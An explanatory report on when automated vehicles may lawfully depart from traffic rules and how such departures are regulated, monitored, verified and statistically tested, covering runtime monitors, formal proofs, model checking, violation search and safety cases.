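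The United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) oversees vehicle regulations that many countries apply. Its Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, requires the system to follow the traffic rules of the country where it is driving, so any exception has to come from national law. Approval authorities check the system before it goes on sale.

Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to a manufacturer when its driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The manufacturer must report the notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles. This procedure creates no new exceptions to traffic law. California courts have accepted necessity as a defence for human drivers, and D'Amato and colleagues quote a judge who wrote that nobody need "bleed to death at the altar of the Vehicle Code". It is less clear how a company would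 raise a necessity defence against a notice, because the defence developed for defendants in criminal trials.

Germany goes furthest in requiring a person to decide at the time. A technical supervisor must approve a departure from the traffic rules before the vehicle makes it. A rolling stop would never go to the supervisor for approval, because a car at a stop sign can stop and then continue lawfully.

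### Strict compliance against permitted departures

Strict compliance makes a vehicle easier to predict and to police. A camera can show whether a car stopped, but an officer at the roadside can't tell whether its software had "sufficient visibility". D'Amato and colleagues add that strict compliance gives lawmakers more control, because compliant vehicles slow down when lawmakers lower a speed limit, whereas many human drivers ignore the change. Some respondents to the Law Commission's consultation feared that any tolerance above the speed limit would become the new limit.

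The other side can reply that traffic law has never relied on strict compliance. Reed and colleagues point out that police often ignore minor breaches or only give a warning, and that most breaches go unseen. An automated vehicle records everything it does, so the same rules would constrain it more than they have ever constrained people. Strict compliance can also do harm, for example by holding up an ambulance.

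Even D'Amato and colleagues allow departures to prevent a collision, so the two sides disagree mainly about routine departures, when nobody is about to get hurt and the rule is merely inconvenient. The objection to company discretion is strong in these cases. Tesla's rolling stops saved passengers a second or two, while any added risk fell on cyclists and pedestrians who had not agreed to it. A company that sells convenience also has a motive to judge that risk to be small.

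Human drivers impose the same risk on others every day, but Suryana and colleagues contrast people's case-by-case decisions with the trade-offs that designers must encode across all vehicles. If each of the 53,822 recalled cars had rolled through two stop signs a day, the fleet would have made about 39 million rolling stops a year. At a risk of one crash per 10 million rolling stops, that is about four crashes a year. One driver with the same habit would expect a crash only once in roughly 14,000 years, and so would never notice the danger.

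Scale also makes departures easier to control. Because the fleet follows one policy, a regulator can inspect it, demand evidence and have it changed everywhere. A single update removed rolling stops from Tesla's cars, and nothing comparable exists for human drivers. Needless waiting also adds up across a fleet. In the same example, two-second stops would take about 22,000 hours a year. A fleet's repetition of its choices is therefore a reason for public control of departures, but not for banning them all.

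How that control should work depends on how urgent the departure is. All-way stops are predictable, so Tesla could have asked state legislatures for an exception and offered data to support it. If they had agreed, its seven conditions would have become part of the law, and police and other road users would have known about them. When a child is in front of a car, there is no time to ask for permission. Such departures need a general standard set beforehand and a review afterwards by someone other than the manufacturer.

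The stalled van is between these two cases. The car doesn't need to cross the line to avoid an imminent collision, and legislators cannot foresee every obstruction, but there is time to ask a human supervisor. Giving that supervisor the power to refuse is reasonable if they can see enough of the road. Companies will dislike the delay and the cost of the staff, particularly where a human driver would go round the van without hesitating.

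## How departures from traffic law are monitored and tested

A supervisor who approves a departure from traffic law, or a regulator who permits it for a whole fleet, needs a way to tell whether the vehicle was right to make it. Most of the tools researchers have built check whether a vehicle obeyed the rules, which is easier to determine.

A runtime monitor is a program that checks this during driving. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Online legal driving behavior monitoring for self-driving vehicles*, present one for Chinese traffic law. They identified 25 articles on how motor vehicles must drive and selected six rules for their study, four for motorways and two for junctions. Each rule has a trigger, which determines whether it applies at that moment, and a judgment, which determines whether the vehicle is keeping it. For example:

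on a motorway, below 100 km/h, with a vehicle ahead in the lane ⇒ gap of more than 50 metres.

The triggers keep the monitor from applying a rule where it doesn't belong, such as a left-turn ban at a junction where left turns are allowed. They also save computing time, because the rules are nested. Overtaking includes changing lanes, and changing lanes includes driving on the lane line. If the car isn't touching a line, the monitor can skip the rules on lane changes and overtaking.

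### Turning "impede" into a number

The law specifies the 50-metre gap, but other articles use vague terms such as "impede" and "interfere". Yu and colleagues set thresholds for these terms using aerial recordings of Chinese traffic, which covered 53,761 vehicle paths on motorways and 30,953 at four city junctions. They applied the principles that a manoeuvre should not risk a crash or make other vehicles change their behaviour. For instance, they counted a vehicle as disturbed if it braked at more than 0.7 metres per second squared.

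| Wording of the rule | Threshold | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Do not drive on the line between lanes | 6 seconds on the line | 99% of complete lane changes took no longer |
| Do not impede the vehicle ahead when changing lanes | 1.8 seconds to a collision | Most drivers kept at least this much |
| Do not impede the vehicle behind in the new lane | 0 to 50 metres, depending on speed | Whether the vehicle behind was disturbed or too close |
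| Do not interfere with oncoming traffic when turning left | 3.4 seconds between the two vehicles' arrival times | Whether the oncoming vehicle was disturbed or too close |

The minimum distance to the vehicle behind, in metres, is 13.6 − 3.4 × Δv, where Δv is the lane-changing car's speed minus the speed of the vehicle behind, in metres per second. The lane-changing car needs 13.6 metres if the speeds are equal and 30.6 metres if the vehicle behind is 5 metres per second faster.

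Drivers differ so much that no such line separates acceptable lane changes from unacceptable ones. Some brake for a car that pulls in far ahead of them, and others don't react to one that pulls in close. The vehicle behind was clearly disturbed in 33 of 767 usable lane changes. With the chosen line, the monitor produced 160 false alarms and missed 8 violations. If those 33 cases were the only real violations, it flagged 25 correctly. Yu and colleagues say that a monitor for law enforcement should produce few false alarms, and this one would not be a fair basis for fines. It could still help engineers choose which recordings to review.

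### A rule without an exception for congestion

Yu and colleagues then ran the monitor on every vehicle in the recordings.

| Rule | Vehicles or manoeuvres checked | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Motorway speed limits, including minimum speeds | 18,953 | 95% |
| Following distance | 18,261 | 84% |
| Lane changes | 3,729 | 19% |
| Traffic lights | 12,994 | 10% |
| Driving on a lane line | 4,181 | 4% |
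| Giving way when turning left | 5,467 | 2% |

The motorways were congested, so most vehicles could not reach the minimum speed or keep the minimum gap. One car was doing 55.5 km/h in a lane with a minimum of 100 km/h, and was 19.7 metres behind the next vehicle instead of the required 50. If it had sped up to meet the minimum speed, it would have hit the vehicle ahead. The monitor recorded two violations because the encoded rules have no exception for congestion, and because it checks only a vehicle's behaviour, not the reasons for it.

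These percentages don't measure the monitor's accuracy, because Yu and colleagues set the thresholds and tested the monitor on the same recordings. For the vague rules, there was also no independent record of which vehicles had broken the law.

They also installed the monitor in a self-driving commercial vehicle and staged three violations on a test road: following too closely, cutting in, and driving along a lane line. It detected all three, taking about 1.3 milliseconds per check, so computing time is not an obstacle. But the test included no justified departure, such as straddling a line to leave room for someone changing a wheel. The monitor would flag that after six seconds, but would ignore a car that straddled the line for five seconds for no reason.

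### Monitors since 2024

Jian and colleagues monitored 20 driving systems at a national competition and found that more than half failed to give way properly, for example to emergency vehicles or to pedestrians at marked crossings. They conclude that planners should distinguish where a vehicle can physically go from where it may legally go.

Other tools intervene as well as detect violations. *Argus* (2025), a framework for keeping driving software safe, cites REDriver, which enforces rules during driving, and FixDrive, which automatically repairs driving behaviour for $0.08 per violation. A missing exception is more serious in a tool that enforces rules. Without Rule 129's exception, a monitor would wrongly report a car for passing the stalled van, while an enforcer would keep the car behind it.

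*MakSafe* (Labzhaniia, Deantoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that checks manoeuvres before the vehicle makes them. It builds a tree of the vehicle's options, forecasts the traffic along each branch and checks each branch separately. In one example, the rule is that the car must never be within two seconds of a collision, and the car approaches a fork at 5 metres per second. The left branch is safe because the vehicle in that lane is moving at the same speed. The right branch breaks the rule because the vehicle in that lane is 5.5 metres ahead and moving at only 2 metres per second, so the car would hit it in about 1.8 seconds. If the car slows to 2 metres per second, it doesn't reach the fork within two seconds, so there is no violation.

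One check takes 23 to 61 millionths of a second, so a planner could compare many options. This is useful because justifying a departure from traffic law means comparing it with the alternatives. But the verdicts hold only if other vehicles keep the acceleration the program assumes. Labzhaniia and colleagues also do not deal with legal exceptions.

The two-second limit would also be too short for passing the stalled van. Suppose a car pulls out at 20 km/h when an oncoming car doing 60 km/h is 60 metres away. They would meet in 2.7 seconds, so the rule is satisfied when the car pulls out. It is broken 0.7 seconds later, when the car is already in the oncoming lane and needs more than four more seconds to finish the pass. The program can forecast further ahead, and its speed tests included six-second forecasts, but a longer forecast depends more heavily on assumptions about what other drivers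 will do.

### Five checks for a departure

To check compliance, a program compares a recording with a formal rule. To verify that a departure was justified, a checker has to establish five things:

1. The formal rule means the same as the legal one.
2. The facts were as the vehicle believed.
3. An exception applied or, if the law has none, an accepted reason for breaking the rule.
4. No lawful alternative was good enough.
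5. The departure went no further than it needed to.

Rule 129 of Britain's Highway Code lets a car cross a solid white line to pass a stalled van if the road is clear. The formal version of the rule must include that condition, or the checker would approve a car that pulled out into oncoming traffic.

The van was stationary because it had broken down, not because it was queueing, and the oncoming lane was free for the 120 metres calculated earlier. The car's log records the software's estimates of these facts, which may be wrong.

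Whether an exception applied depends on what "necessary" and "clear" mean. In a country without the exception, the checker needs another standard, and the same recording can pass or fail depending on which one is used. The crossing would violate the principles of D'Amato and colleagues because no collision was imminent, but it might be acceptable under the guidelines of Suryana and colleagues if safety was fully maintained.

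Lawful alternatives are harder to check because the car did not take them. Waiting is nearly always lawful, so somebody has to decide how long a wait is too long. If the van drove off 20 seconds after the car passed it, the crossing was unnecessary, but the car may not have been able to know that. The checker should use the information available at the time, so the log must include the options that the planner considered and rejected. The log will not show a lawful path that the planner overlooked. A reachability check like the one in SanDRA can help here because it overestimates where the car could go. If it finds no lawful way past the van, there is none, as long as its inputs and rules are right.

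Passing the van took 30 metres in the oncoming lane, or 5.4 seconds at 20 km/h. A car that stayed there for nine seconds at that speed drove 20 metres further than it needed to. But the shortest pass is not always the best, because a car that cuts in tightly may hit a driver standing in front of the van. The checker therefore needs a range of acceptable passes.

If each of these five checks is right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right in only 77% of cases.

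### When the monitor shares the car's mistake

The monitor built by Yu and colleagues gets its data from the vehicle's own driving system. If that system misses an oncoming motorcycle, the monitor has no record of it either, and will wrongly report that the lane was clear when the car pulled out.

Suppose a car's perception system misses an oncoming vehicle in 1 of every 10,000 passes. If a monitor has its own sensors and independently misses 1 vehicle in 100, both will miss the vehicle in only 1 pass in a million. A monitor that relies on the car's list of detected objects would leave the rate at 1 in 10,000, because it can't detect a vehicle missing from that list. It could still detect when the planner fails to account for a motorcycle that is on the list.

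Perception errors are a bigger problem when checking departures than when checking most rules. A speed check needs only the car's speed and the limit, while the exception for the van requires the oncoming lane to be clear. If the car misses an object in that lane, the exception appears to apply, so the same error causes the departure and makes the check accept it. Sartor and Wyner's validator has the same weakness.

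Later data can expose some of these errors. If the car first detects an oncoming vehicle 40 metres away, two seconds after pulling out, and the two are closing at 80 km/h, they were about 84 metres apart when the car pulled out, well short of 120. A checker that works backwards in this way would find that the lane had not been clear, but only if the car detected the other vehicle at some point. Otherwise, investigators need raw sensor recordings, roadside cameras or reports from other drivers.

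### Machine-checked proof

A proof can cover every possible input, which no amount of driving can. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues formalised part of the German law on overtaking using Isabelle, a program that checks each step of a mathematical proof.

One formalization of overtaking rules marks four moments in the maneuver: when the car first touches the lane line, when it is fully in the left lane, when it touches the line again, and when it is fully back. Three rules in temporal logic require the car to keep a safe distance from vehicles behind while it moves out, return as soon as possible, and not obstruct the vehicle it has overtaken. A proof in the Isabelle theorem prover shows that the distance checker approves a gap exactly when it avoids a collision, given the assumed braking and reaction times.

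The required gap depends on those assumptions. A car doing 16.7 metres per second behind one doing 11.1 needs a gap of about 26 metres if its driver reacts in one second and both cars brake at 8 metres per second squared. On a wet road where both can brake at only 4, it needs about 36 metres. A program with the dry-road values would approve a gap of 30 metres on the wet road, which is too short, even though the proof would still be valid. The proof also assumes that the recorder in the car has accurate data on other vehicles, so it does not solve the problem of shared perception.

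Rizaldi and colleagues tested the program on one simulated overtaking manoeuvre. The manoeuvre satisfied every rule except the one about returning to the lane as soon as possible. They had formalised this rule to mean that the car starts to return exactly when it is safe, and the car returned too late. It passed when they required it to return only when it was safe, but no proof can determine which version the lawmakers meant.

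Rizaldi and Althoff argue in *Formalising Traffic Rules for Accountability of Autonomous Vehicles* that a vehicle proven to always obey the traffic rules cannot be held responsible for a collision. A vehicle that crosses a line on the road when no written exception allows it cannot use this defence. Its makers would have to prove that it followed some other standard and persuade a court to accept that standard.

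Proofs can include a planned fallback. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) considers a car pulling over. When the car switches to its fallback controller, the proof no longer guarantees that it reaches its goal, but still guarantees a slightly weaker distance requirement. The proof relies heavily on the assumption that other vehicles do not hit the car from behind. A proof about departures from traffic law could similarly state which rule no longer applies and which requirements still hold.

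### Model checking

Model checking tests a driving program's decisions by exploring every situation in a simplified model of the program. According to Manas and colleagues, König and others have used model checking to verify that an automated vehicle's decisions follow formalised traffic rules.

Suppose a program crosses the line only if it believes that the van is stationary, the lane is clear and a supervisor has approved. Three yes-or-no beliefs have eight combinations, and a model checker can confirm that the program crosses in only one of them. With 20 such beliefs there are about a million combinations, which a computer can still handle.

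The method is most useful for sequences of events. For example, the supervisor may approve the manoeuvre while the lane is clear, and a lorry may then come round the bend before the car moves. If the program doesn't check the lane again, the model checker will find this sequence. The checker would also quickly find that Sartor and Wyner's runtime clause exempts a car that is late for a meeting, if someone had specified that lateness is not an excuse.

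Exceptions are easy to include because they are part of the program's logic. But the method establishes only that the program decides correctly given the information it has. If that information wrongly indicates that the lane is clear, the method counts crossing as a correct decision.

### Searching for violations

In *LawBreaker*, Sun, Poskitt and colleagues (2022) search for scenes in which driving software breaks traffic laws. They write each law in a language based on signal temporal logic (STL) and work out the different ways to violate it. Their program then generates simulated scenes, keeps those in which the software came closest to a violation, and combines and alters them to make new ones. It can change the weather, the speed and position of other vehicles, and where the car starts.

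Of 60 relevant Chinese rules, the researchers could express 57 and test 24 in their simulator. The driving software, Baidu's Apollo, broke 14 of the 24, and 173 of the generated scenes ended in accidents. In one scene, the car hesitated at a yellow light for so long that it crossed the junction on red. A later paper, *Testing Automated Driving Systems by Breaking Many Laws Efficiently* (2023), counts 81 ways to violate 13 articles of Chinese law.

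LawBreaker encodes some written exceptions, but its treatment of them shows how easily an encoding can go wrong. Chinese law lets drivers turn right at a red light if they don't hinder anyone. The printed formula requires a right-turning car at a red light to be moving within two time steps if nobody has priority. This turns a permission into a duty, so a cautious car that waits for green counts as breaking the law. If a pedestrian has priority, the formula for this article requires nothing of the right-turning car, although the law forbids hindering the pedestrian.

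The tests also gave Apollo the true positions of surrounding objects, because its perception software was still under development. The violations therefore came from other parts of the system. Such a search can prove that a fault exists but not that there are none. Sun and colleagues also count every breach of an encoded rule as a fault, so a person would still have to review the scenes to find any justified departures.

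### Road statistics

Statistics can reflect faults in any part of the vehicle. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware, an open-source driving system, in simulated city traffic. It crashed about 3 times per 1,000 miles, while human drivers in Michigan crash about 3 times per million miles.

Crashes that rare would take too long to measure in ordinary simulated traffic, so Liu and colleagues made dangerous events more common and corrected for this afterwards. If a simulation makes a dangerous manoeuvre 1,000 times as frequent as on real roads, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash.

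They also tested 14 separate skills, of which Autoware passed six. One was handling a stopped vehicle that partly blocks the lane. Autoware never crashed in this test, but it stayed too far from the vehicle in 67% of cases. Passing required only avoiding collisions, so the result doesn't show whether the car could have lawfully crossed a line or whether it waited needlessly.

| Method | What it can establish | What it assumes | Exceptions |
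|---|---|---|---|
| Proof (Rizaldi and colleagues) | The checking program applies its definitions correctly | Accurate recordings, braking values and reaction times | None |
| Model checking | The program never makes a forbidden choice in the model | True beliefs, and a model that matches the software | Yes, if engineers include them |
| Search (Sun and colleagues) | The software breaks a rule in particular scenes | Correct encoding and, in these tests, perfect perception | Some written ones |
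| Statistics (Liu and colleagues) | How often failures happen | Test conditions that resemble real driving | None, unless someone classifies each departure |

### How many encounters are enough

Suppose a company wants to show that its cars wrongly cross a solid line in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters with a stationary vehicle. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs enough encounters to bring this chance down to 5% when p is 0.0001:

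0.9999ⁿ = 0.05, so n ≈ 30,000.

Dividing 3 by the rate gives a quick approximation. If one failure occurs, the company needs about 47,000 encounters in total.

A large fleet could collect 30,000 encounters fairly quickly, but they may be much weaker evidence than they seem, partly because the software changes. If the fleet has 2,000 such encounters a week and receives an update every six weeks, each version gets 12,000, which supports only a rate of 1 in 4,000. The company can combine encounters from several versions only if it can show that the updates did not affect this behaviour. That is hard to judge. For example, a change to Waymo's prediction software led its cars to pass stopped school buses.

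Encounters are also rarely independent. A hundred cars that pass the same broken-down lorry on the same afternoon test nearly the same thing a hundred times. Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of encounters by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number in each cluster and r is how similar they are, from 0 to 1. With clusters of 100 and a similarity of 0.1, 30,000 encounters count as about 2,750 independent ones, which support a failure rate of about 1 in 900.

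Rare exceptions are the hardest to test. Suppose only 1 in 500 stationary vehicles justifies crossing the line, and the others are in queues or can be passed within the lane. Then 30,000 encounters include 60 justified crossings. Even if the car handled all 60 correctly, it could still get up to 5% of such cases wrong. Testing justified crossings as thoroughly as the other cases would take 15 million encounters. Staged tests can add more justified crossings, but only of the kinds that testers think of.

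These figures hold only if somebody recognises every failure. If reviewers notice only half of them, 30,000 encounters without a recorded failure support a claim of at most 1 failure in 5,000. If the company relies on a monitor that shares the car's perception, it may never count the most dangerous failures.

### A safety case for departures

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For departures from traffic law, it would have to begin with a narrow claim, because "the car breaks rules only when justified" is too vague to test. A testable claim would be that, in daylight on two-lane roads with a 50 km/h limit, the car wrongly crosses a solid line to pass a stationary vehicle in fewer than 1 in 10,000 encounters. The claim should also limit needless waits, for example to fewer than 1 in 20 encounters, because a car that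 never crosses the line would meet the first target.

The case should name the law or public body that permits the departure and include a formal version of the rule that lawyers have compared with the original. It should also record who chose the thresholds, such as the length of a reasonable wait.

Proof or model checking can then support the claim that the software crosses only when its estimates indicate that the conditions are met. The company needs separate evidence that those estimates are accurate, with an error rate for each one. For the van, the most important error rate is how often the car classifies an occupied lane as clear, measured with sensors other than its own. A search for violations should look for needless waits as well as wrongful crossings.

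For each real departure, the car should store raw sensor data, the alternatives it considered, its reason and how long it was over the line. People outside the company should apply the five checks to a random sample of departures and to a sample of occasions when the car waited. The statistics should be separate for each software version and kind of exception, and should allow for clustering.

The case also has to specify when the permission ends. If the target is one wrongful crossing in 10,000 encounters, the expected number in the first 1,000 is 0.1, so three would be strong evidence that the claim is false. The company should agree in advance to stop the departures at that point and let someone else decide when they resume, because violations may continue after an update, as Waymo's did around school buses.
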